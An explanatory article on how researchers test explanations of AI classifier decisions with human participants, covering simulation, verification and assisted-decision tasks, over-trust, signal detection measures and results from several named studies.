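# Testing explanations of AI decisions: asking people to predict the model's output or to check a prediction they are shown

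## The two kinds of task and what each asks of a participant

Many AI systems assign an input to a class, such as a photograph to one of 200 bird species or a loan application to "approve" or "refuse". The predicted label is the class or answer that the model outputs, whether or not it is right, and the true label is the correct one. An explanation of a single decision is additional material that a person sees along with the input, meant to show why the model produced that predicted label.

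An explanation can highlight the words that counted most towards a text's label, or lay a heatmap over the regions that mattered in an image. Other explanations point to similar past examples. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compares heatmaps with classifiers of this kind, which match patches of a new image to patches of training images. Language models can also write a reason in ordinary sentences.

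Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's notion of fairness may be too abstract to program. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the specification left out. Finding out whether people do notice requires testing them, which researchers have mostly not done. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. Their search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some human studies, but even a tenfold undercount would only bring the share to 7%.

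Many of those 128 papers asked participants for little more than an opinion on whether the method was explainable. Such opinions seem to be weak evidence. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants rate explanations and also predict the model's behaviour, and found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. Researchers can instead set a task with right and wrong answers. They either hide the predicted label and ask the participant to supply it, or show the label and ask the participant to judge it or make a decision with its help.

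### One film review, four questions

Hase and Bansal trained a classifier to label excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. One excerpt read: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The classifier labeled it "positive". The paper does not give the true label, but most readers would say "negative", so suppose the classifier was wrong.

Participants could see one of several explanations. LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". A prototype model, which labels a review by finding the most similar known case, matched the excerpt to a review that described another film as not great but "perfectly acceptable".

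In forward simulation, the participant sees the review and an explanation and must predict the classifier's output. The correct answer is "positive" because that is the label the classifier predicted. Someone who answers "negative" has understood the review but gets no credit. The predicted label must be hidden, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, or participants could read off the answer. Designs differ on whether participants see an explanation of the item they are tested on. Hase and Bansal left it out because many explanations reveal the output. Their participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the output for new inputs without any.

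People find it hard to set the true label aside. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a reading-comprehension model to follow a silly rule: find the last word of the question and pick the first place where it occurs in the passage. They then asked participants to predict the model's answers. Without explanations, participants gave the model's answer 16% of the time and the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after each question.

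In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the review, the classifier's original label ("positive"), an explanation of that label, and then an edited version of the review: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The wording is awkward because an algorithm made the edits. The participant must predict the classifier's output for the edited review. The correct answer is whatever label the classifier gives it, which here is "positive" again. The LIME weights suggest this answer, since the edited review keeps both favourable words and replaces "sucks" with a word of similar meaning. Repeating the original label doesn't help on average, because Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that the output stayed the same only half the time.

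In verification, the participant sees the same review, predicted label and explanation, but no edit, and must say whether the label is right. Here the correct answer is "no". To score the response, a researcher needs both the predicted label and the true one. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ran this test with images. Each participant saw a picture, the classifier's label, a confidence score and, in most conditions, up to five similar training images, and answered yes or no. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked the same question about a language model's answers and its written reasons. That study was aimed at people who had enough background to follow the reasoning but couldn't check the answer themselves, which is probably the position many people are in when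 they see such explanations in practice.

An assisted decision task can use the same screen and change only the question, asking participants whether the review is positive or negative. Participants give their own answer, which is scored against the true label, in this case "negative". *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) cites a higher-stakes example, in which participants saw a machine's prediction and explanation and predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

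Chen and colleagues sorted 32 human studies by what the participants had to work out. In their notation, f(x) is the true label of an input x, and g(x) is the model's predicted label. The model error z(x) is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. For the film review, f(x) is "negative", g(x) is "positive" and z(x) is 1.

| Task | Predicted label on screen? | What the participant must work out | Correct answer for the review |
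|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | No | g(x) | "Positive" |
| Counterfactual simulation | For the original only | g(x′), where x′ is the edited review | "Positive" |
| Verification | Yes | z(x) | "The label is wrong" |
| Assisted decision | Yes | f(x) | "Negative" |

Chen and colleagues note that verification and assisted decision are equivalent when there are only two classes, because anyone who judges "positive" to be wrong has also answered "negative". This isn't true with 200 bird species. Rejecting one species leaves 199, so a participant can pass the verification task without knowing which species the bird is.

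Hiding the label does not alone make a test a simulation task. Kim and colleagues showed participants four candidate predictions for one image, each with its explanation but without the class name, and asked which was correct. They left the names out so that people would use the explanations instead of what they already knew about the classes, but the correct answer was still the true label.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, borrowed this design for a pilot study in which 33 people identified birds in photographs, and scored each choice against both the true species and the classifier's prediction. With explanations from the researchers' own classifier, participants picked the true species in 43.4% of trials and the predicted species in 51.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Tomczyk and colleagues report the second figure as a measure of how well people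 could predict the model. That reading is generous, because participants were asked for the true species and warned that the model could be wrong, so they were not trying to predict its output.

### Two senses of verification

"Verification" has another meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, told participants that a machine learning system had worked out the food preferences of a group of aliens. The explanation was a short list of rules, one of which assigned "dairy or vegetables" to an alien when the setting was "rainy and grumpy or calm". Participants saw some facts about an alien, the rules and a recommended food, and had to say whether the food would satisfy the alien. The answer is yes if the recommendation is milk and the alien is grumpy on a rainy day.

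Participants had no prior knowledge of alien diets, and each question concerned a different alien, so they had only the rules to go on. In the workshop version of the paper, Lage and colleagues describe the question as whether the system "agrees with the recommendation based on the explanation". Their participants were checking whether a label followed from an explanation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to check whether the label was actually correct.

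For the film review, the two checks give opposite results. "Positive" is the wrong label, but it does follow from the LIME explanation. The favourable words and the method's starting value add up to 1.04, and subtracting 0.23 for "sucks" leaves roughly 0.8, on a scale where values near 1 mean that the classifier strongly favours "positive". A participant can judge whether the label is right by reading only the review, but without the explanation they could only guess whether the label follows from it.

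Checking a label against an explanation is closer to forward simulation, with an added step. The participant works out which label the explanation implies, then compares it with the one on the screen. The response times fit this account. In two of the three experiments by Lage and colleagues, verification questions took about 14 and 15 seconds longer than simulation questions. In the other, the difference was about 4 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. Only checking a label against the world tests whether people catch a model's mistakes, and "verification task" without further qualification means that check.

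### Where the simulation tasks come from

Both simulation tasks, but not verification, come from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who wanted experiments that would measure the quality of an explanation without a particular application in mind. They wanted the result to depend on the explanation alone, whether or not the model's prediction was correct, so they defined forward simulation as a task in which the participant must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output".

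Their counterfactual task required participants to say what should change in the input to obtain a different, desired output, which is more than the current task requires. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the edits themselves, because asking participants to invent edits is hard to do at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task as Hase and Bansal do and applies it to explanations of language models' behaviour.

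Doshi-Velez and Kim placed the simulation tasks at the middle of three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, real users do real tasks. Doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help, for example, and the researcher evaluates their diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation has lay people do simplified tasks, which costs less and allows researchers to recruit from a far larger pool of participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. The researcher computes a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of features a model uses, preferably a measure that earlier experiments with people have shown to be sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim intended the levels to inform one another but left open which features of a real task a simplified one must keep.

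The two kinds of task may differ in how free participants are to ignore the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, built a simulation task and an assisted decision task from the same 24 pictures of plates of food. In the simulation task, participants saw a plate, its true fat content and an explanation, which was either four similar plates or a list of ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. They were then asked, "What will the AI decide?" Giving them the true fat content kept their own knowledge of nutrition from affecting the test. In the decision task, participants saw the AI's recommendation instead of the fat content, with nearly the same explanation, and had to decide for themselves whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the plate's nutrients.

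The simulation task directs people's attention to the AI by asking about it. The decision task asks about the food, with a recommendation already on the screen. Studying the reasons for that recommendation takes effort, which people tend to avoid, even for medical diagnoses, as Buçinca and colleagues note. Hiding the predicted label therefore gets participants to attend to the explanation, but it somewhat reduces ecological validity (how far a study's conditions resemble those in which its results are meant to hold). Showing the label brings the test closer to real use, but participants may then accept a wrong prediction without reading the explanation.

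## When the prediction is shown: copying and over-trust

In a verification task, a participant can click "right" after only glancing at the film review, the label "positive" and the LIME weights. This answer is usually scored as correct, because deployed models tend to be right.

The case against showing the label is that participants can copy it without using the explanation. Copying takes less effort than thinking, so many people will do it. Those who do read the explanation may become more willing to accept the label even when it is wrong, since explanation methods produce reasons for whatever the model predicted. If so, a researcher can't credit a high score to the explanation.

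Participants can copy the label they are shown. Experiments have produced varying results on how often they do so and on whether explanations make them accept more wrong labels.

Copying and over-trust are different. Copying a label is not a mistake when the label is right, and a participant can over-trust the model without copying, by studying a plausible explanation and then accepting a wrong label. Participants answer "right" in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from one response which happened.

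### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a model's predicted labels are right on 80 of 100 items. A participant who accepts every label scores 80%. If the researcher instead builds a test set from 50 right labels and 50 wrong ones, the same participant scores 50%. The score drops only because a smaller share of the labels is right, since the participant accepts every label in both tests.

In general, let p be the share of labels that are right, a the share of right labels that the participant accepts, and b the share of wrong labels that the participant accepts. Then

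score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The rates a and b describe the participant, and p describes the test set. Readers can't separate the two from the score alone, as an example with three invented participants shows.

| Participant | Right labels accepted (a) | Wrong labels accepted (b) | Score if 80% of labels are right | Score if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
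| Even-handed | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 77% | 67% |

The even-handed participant catches more than two thirds of the model's mistakes but ranks last when 80% of the labels are right. The ranking reverses on the balanced set, so the same participant ranks first there.

The lenient participant may look like a worse judge than the even-handed one, but the two are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. They differ only in how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two qualities, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people taking advice from a model. Let z(q) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share q of the area to its left, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

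- discrimination, d′ = z(a) − z(b)
- leaning, c = −½ × [z(a) + z(b)]

A higher d′ means that the participant is better at telling right labels from wrong ones. A negative c means that they tend to accept labels, and a positive c means that they tend to reject them. The even-handed and lenient participants both have a d′ of about 1, but c is 0 for the even-handed one and about −0.5 for the lenient one. Someone who accepts 95% of right labels and 95% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0, but still scores 77% when 80% of the labels are right, the same as the lenient participant.

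Suppose that people who see only the label behave like the even-handed participant, and that adding an explanation makes them behave like the lenient one. The explanation would not have made anyone better at spotting mistakes. The researcher would still report a gain of 8 percentage points with a model that is right 80% of the time, and a loss of 2 points with a balanced set.

Real participants can be strongly biased towards accepting answers. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge answers to questions about short passages. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, with the passage on the screen. Participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). Pooling everyone gives a d′ of roughly 1.7 and a c of roughly −0.8, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly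 well but were biased towards accepting both. The overall score of 73% doesn't show this bias.

### Lai and Tan's hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, show how much this matters in an assisted decision task. Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones. People are known to be bad at this task. A simple linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly.

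Lai and Tan compared nine conditions with 80 participants in each. Everyone saw three training reviews with their answers and then judged 20 new ones. In the control condition participants saw only the review. Three conditions gave an explanation but hid the label:

- the ten most heavily weighted words, all highlighted in one colour
- a heatmap, which shaded those ten words by weight
- the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data

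The highlighting didn't indicate which label a word supported, because that would have revealed the predicted label. The other five conditions showed the predicted label alone, with a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate, with the similar reviews, with the heatmap, or with a fake heatmap that shaded words at random.

Participants in the control condition were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Highlighted words and heatmaps without the label helped slightly, but Lai and Tan found no statistically significant effect from showing similar reviews. The slight gain may have come partly from the training reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a deceptive training review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

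Showing the label made a much bigger difference:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Label only | 61.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| (The model alone) | 87% |

Adding the heatmap seems to raise accuracy by more than 10 points over the label alone, but participants followed wrong labels at almost the same rate as right ones. Lai and Tan report that participants shown the label and heatmap gave the same answer as the model on 78.7% of reviews and were right on 72.5%. Since the model was right on 87% of the reviews, these figures imply that participants followed about 79% of the right labels and about 74% of the wrong ones.

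So the participants barely distinguished between them. Someone who followed the label on a random 78.7% of reviews, without reading them, would have scored 71.2%. Participants using their own judgement and the heatmap scored little more than one percentage point higher.

The random heatmap supports this reading. It contained no information about the model, yet participants who saw it followed the label 73.4% of the time, more often than those who saw the label alone. With the real heatmap, participants followed the label 78.7% of the time. So the explanation's content mattered somewhat, but part of its effect came from simply showing an explanation. Participants followed correct labels more often than wrong ones in all five conditions with a label, but the difference was statistically significant only with the stated accuracy and, oddly, with the random heatmap.

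Participants' reliance on the model also changed for reasons that had little to do with the model itself. In a further experiment, Lai and Tan falsely told people that the model was about 50% accurate. That is no better than guessing in a two-way choice, but participants followed the model's labels more than when they were told nothing about accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times.

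### When the model is no better than the person

The hotel reviews are an extreme case, because the model was so much better than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same imbalance in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In each one, the model would have done better alone than with the person. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, the model 75%, and people with the model's help 74%. When the model is more accurate than people, an explanation can improve results just by getting people to disagree with the model less often.

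Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the model was about as accurate as people. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each condition had around 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether they had been right. For the reviews, a bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by always copying the model.

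The comparison group saw the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, a short written argument. Some explanations supported only the predicted answer, and others supported both the predicted answer and the runner-up.

People and model together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the predicted label. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person to be as convincing as possible did no better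 than automatic ones.

For the book reviews, by contrast, an explanation of the predicted label improved accuracy by about 5% on the items that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues guess that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who became warier after seeing several of them and getting feedback. That seems plausible. Whatever the reason, the result means that explanations don't always increase over-trust.

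Participants' comments suggest why explanations so rarely helped people catch mistakes. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of written comments about how people had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the model's reasoning, and 9% said they used the highlights to skim the review faster.

These experiments used classifiers and multiple-choice models that are now old. Language models usually give fluent reasons for their answers, even when nobody asks for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how those reasons affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response that the researchers had prepared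 using ChatGPT and Perplexity and attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. Participants weren't told that half of the answers were wrong. The responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
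| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones. Average accuracy across both rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, still below the 50% anyone could get by copying every answer. Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

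In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answer was often what the participant already believed. Agreement therefore doesn't measure only copying, even when the model is wrong, and a researcher also needs to know what people would have answered on their own.

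One way to measure copying is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the prediction. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them an AI's predictions, which were right half the time. When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Plausible-sounding explanations made up by ChatGPT didn't increase switching. The study was small and covered only pop songs, and people who have just committed to an answer may be unusually reluctant to give it up.

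### Following a better model can be sensible

Accepting some wrong labels can be reasonable when a person can't reliably spot the model's mistakes, because the alternative is to reject many right ones. If the model is usually right, accepting is the better choice.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a participant has a d′ of 1. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, and if both kinds of mistake count equally, the participant can score at most about 81%. To reach that score, the participant must accept about 97% of the right labels and 81% of the wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the wrong labels would report severe over-trust, even though the participant was making the best possible use of a limited ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

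In an assisted decision task, the person's own accuracy also matters. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for this. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and m the model's. Let a now be the chance that a person who is wrong takes right advice, and b the chance that a person who is right takes wrong advice. Then

final accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × (1 − b) + (1 − h) × m × a.

The first term covers items that both get right. The second covers wrong advice that the person resists, and the third right advice that rescues the person from a mistake. (Multiplying h by m assumes that the person and the model make their mistakes independently, which often isn't true.)

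How readily someone should accept the model's predictions depends on whether they or the model is better at the task. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the model 80%. With the even-handed rates from the first table, 69% and 31%, the final accuracy is 78%, which is lower than the 80% the person would get by copying every prediction. With the lenient rates, 84% and 50%, it is 81%. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 60%, the even-handed rates again give 78%, but the lenient rates give only 74%.

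Anyone who copied the model's label on every hotel review would have scored 87%, well above every group in the experiment. Out of every 100 reviews, participants shown the label and heatmap rejected about 18 correct labels and accepted about 10 wrong ones. They over-trusted the model when it was wrong, but they made more errors by trusting it too little when it was right.

I think this weakens the complaint about people more than the complaint about the test.

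Copying a better model may be wise, but the researcher learns nothing about the explanation from it. In the settings Bansal and colleagues have in mind, such as bail decisions, a person makes the final decision partly to catch the model's mistakes, and someone who accepts 81% of those mistakes catches few of them.

### Making mistakes cheap to find

If people copy because checking is hard work, an explanation that makes checking easy should reduce over-trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of solving the task alone, or of checking the model's answer, against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading a paragraph of reasoning about a passage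 is roughly as much work as reading the passage.

Their five experiments, with 731 participants in all, used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

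The highlighted route made no measurable difference to over-trust in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-trust, and in an exploratory analysis it also made people more accurate. Checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall is fairly quick, even in a maze of that size, which is tedious to solve.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied how much effort checking took. When they wrote the same route out in words ("left, left, up, right"), over-trust was no lower than with the suggestion alone. In another version, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, which made the error hard to miss. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people rarely accept a mistake once they have seen it.

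Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The rate of copying therefore depends partly on what the researcher pays, so it does not measure the explanation alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a correct answer earned two cents.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond mazes. A route through a maze is close to a proof, because if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. Most explanations of AI decisions don't let people verify the answer this way. For example, the LIME weights for the film review show which words moved the classifier towards "positive", but a person could check every weight without learning whether the review is positive.

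The mazes were also unusual because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. Only three of the 12 explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil's share of the continent's population, for example, gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half, not two thirds. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

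### What a label-only group can and cannot repair

A study can control for copying by adding a group that sees the label without the explanation. Since both groups can copy, any difference between them should come from the explanation.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, show what goes wrong when a study has no group that sees only the model's prediction. They asked 300 people to predict either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no help, a third saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule explaining it. On the income task, both groups that saw the prediction clearly outperformed the group with no help, and the difference between those two groups could easily have been chance. The researchers point out that without the prediction-only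 group, they would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from seeing the prediction. On the reoffending task, no group clearly beat another.

Pafla and colleagues included similar groups and got similar results. Participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 79% of the time on one set of questions and 73% on another. With the best explanation for each set, accuracy was 81% and 77%, but these differences could be due to chance. The 81% came from participants who saw a machine-made heatmap, which participants had rated among the least helpful explanations.

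But comparing against a label-only group removes only the copying that would have happened without the explanation. If the explanation makes people accept more labels, that effect stays in the comparison and looks like a benefit whenever the model is usually right. In Lai and Tan's study, participants shown the heatmap scored more than 10 points higher than the label-only group, even though they followed wrong labels almost as often as right ones. To detect this, researchers have to report how often each group accepts right labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. An explanation has helped people tell right labels from wrong ones if they reject more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones, or if d′ rises.

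A third condition with a fake explanation, like the random heatmap, shows how much of the change comes from having any explanation on the screen. It doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a real explanation can be more persuasive than a random one without being more informative about mistakes.

A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret. The explanation may have had two effects that cancelled out, as in the beer reviews, which the separate acceptance rates would reveal. Or participants may never have used the explanation. Highlighted routes made no measurable difference in the medium mazes, but the same kind of route helped in the large ones, so the lack of effect can't have been because the routes contained nothing useful. When a label is shown, people can ignore an informative explanation as easily as an empty one, and comparing them with a label-only group can't reveal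 which kind they ignored.

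## When the prediction is hidden: measuring how well people predict the model

In a simulation task, participants have to predict the model's output without seeing it, so researchers can measure whether explanations help them do so. Researchers had run such tests in many different ways before 2020, but Hase and Bansal argued that none had isolated the effect of the explanations. Their design tries to rule out other causes of higher scores, and later studies have copied it.

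### How the two tests run

Hase and Bansal used two small neural networks. One was the film-review classifier. The other used tabular data, a row of facts about a person, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study tested five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and the prototype model. A third, Anchor, looks for a short if-then rule, such as "if this word is present, the output will very likely stay the same." A fourth, the "decision boundary" method, shows a series of small edits that would flip the label. The fifth, a composite, combined the other four.

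The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person, and ten came back for a second test with a new dataset and a new kind of explanation. After exclusions, 39 user tests and 2,166 responses remained. Each test covered one kind of explanation and one dataset, and each of the ten combinations had about four tests.

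The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again, still without seeing explanations of them.

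Participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

The counterfactual test has only two rounds. In the first, participants predict the model's output for each edited input without an explanation, but they see the original input's true and predicted labels. In the second, they repeat the predictions while viewing an explanation of the model's output for the original input, so they rely less on memory.

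In both tests, the result is the simulation gain:

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Accuracy here means how often a participant correctly predicts the model's output. Someone who predicts 20 of 32 outputs correctly in the first round and 23 in the second goes from 62.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. A negative gain means the participant predicted the model less well after seeing the explanations.

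### Four controls

Participants see explanations for different items from the ones they are tested on. A LIME explanation includes the classifier's estimated probability for a class, so anyone who saw one for a test item could read off the answer, a problem known as label leakage. Three earlier studies showed people explanations of the test items themselves. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input, whose label the participant already knows.

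Participants first make predictions without seeing any explanations, which gives a baseline score. People can often predict a classifier from examples or common sense, so a final score of 70% would mean little without this baseline. Hase and Bansal estimate that participants averaged 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the income data before seeing explanations. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared people who learned from examples with explanations and people who learned from examples alone, so Hase and Bansal seem to be wrong when they write that no earlier evaluation had included a baseline of unexplained examples.

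**Equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.** Many participants will be tempted to answer with the true label. When there are only two classes, the true label matches the model's output exactly when the model is right. If p is the share of right outputs in the test set, someone who always gives the true label therefore scores

p × 100% + (1 − p) × 0% = p.

The review classifier was right on 80.93% of ordinary test reviews, and the income classifier was right on 83.49% of people. On 100 ordinary reviews, a participant who ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would match about 81 of its outputs. If the classifier were right on 50 of the reviews and wrong on the other 50, the same participant would match 50 outputs, no better than guessing at random.

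Hase and Bansal also balanced the classes. A quarter of the items were positives the model labelled correctly, a quarter were negatives it labelled correctly, and the rest were false positives and false negatives. Always answering "positive" therefore also scores 50%.

People's own judgement can still help them predict the classifier on a balanced set, because they may struggle with the same reviews as it does. Suppose a participant correctly labels 95% of the reviews that the classifier gets right, but only 70% of those it gets wrong. If they gave their own opinion as their prediction, they would score ½ × 95% + ½ × 30% = 62.5%. This advantage should be about the same in both rounds, so it mostly cancels out when the gain is calculated.

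Participants should have to answer every item, because if they can skip items, the score favours explanations that cover very few cases. For example, if an Anchor rule applies to only 2 of 32 test reviews, a participant who answers only those two scores 100%. If the same participant has to answer all 32 and guesses on the other 30, the expected score is 17 out of 32, or 53%.

An experiment with a language model as the participant suggests how much the option to decline can affect the results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-3.5 predict GPT-4's answers to edited yes-or-no questions and allowed it to decline. When the edit added background facts to the question, GPT-3.5 made a prediction 67% of the time without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and 95% of the time with it. Counting refusals as wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 82% with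 the reasoning. But on the questions where GPT-3.5 made a prediction, accuracy fell slightly, from 89% to 86%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, the gain would have been about 8 points rather than 21. Hong and Roth required the people in their study to answer every question, but let them mark a guess by giving the lowest confidence rating.

### Two clear gains out of twenty

Hase and Bansal report the gains in percentage points, grouped once by dataset and once by type of test. Every response therefore counts towards two columns of this table:

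| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME on the income data (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032), both in bold, produced gains that are statistically significant at the 5% level. No method clearly helped on the reviews. The composite had the largest gain there, 3.80 points, but the margin of error is about ±11 points.

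Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may have helped only in the counterfactual test because participants in that test could see the explanation next to the input. This fits the complaints about memory in the forward test.

Participants' ratings of the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 7, didn't predict success in the counterfactual test. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is consistent with either no link or a modest one. Prototypes received the lowest average rating on the income data (4.20), although they did best in the counterfactual test overall.

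Later studies found a starker mismatch between how useful people rated explanations and how much those explanations helped them predict the model. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran the four-phase forward test with 36 people, who predicted whether a detector would label a text as human- or machine-written. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but the accuracy of those who saw its explanations fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006).

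*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) used the same four phases with 241 people. The model separated chocolate-bar reviews from unrelated ones. Participants slightly preferred explanations based on words that often appear in chocolate-bar reviews, yet the group that studied those explanations had the worst result, a loss of 3.4 points. Explanations written by GPT-3 ranked a close second and produced a gain of 0.4 points. GPT-3 wrote plausible justifications from the review and the label alone, with no information about how the model worked.

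### A review on which the explanations failed

Hase and Bansal also looked at individual items to see where explanations had gone wrong. The classifier labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." It labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative, so the correct prediction was that the label would change. After seeing explanations, participants were right only 7 times out of 13, and their accuracy was no higher than in the first round with any explanation method.

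Anchor's rule was a single word, "bittersweet". If a review contains the word, the model's output will very probably be positive. But the edit removed the word, and the rule gives no information about reviews without it. The participant needed to know whether "bittersweet" was necessary for the positive label, but the rule only showed that it was enough.

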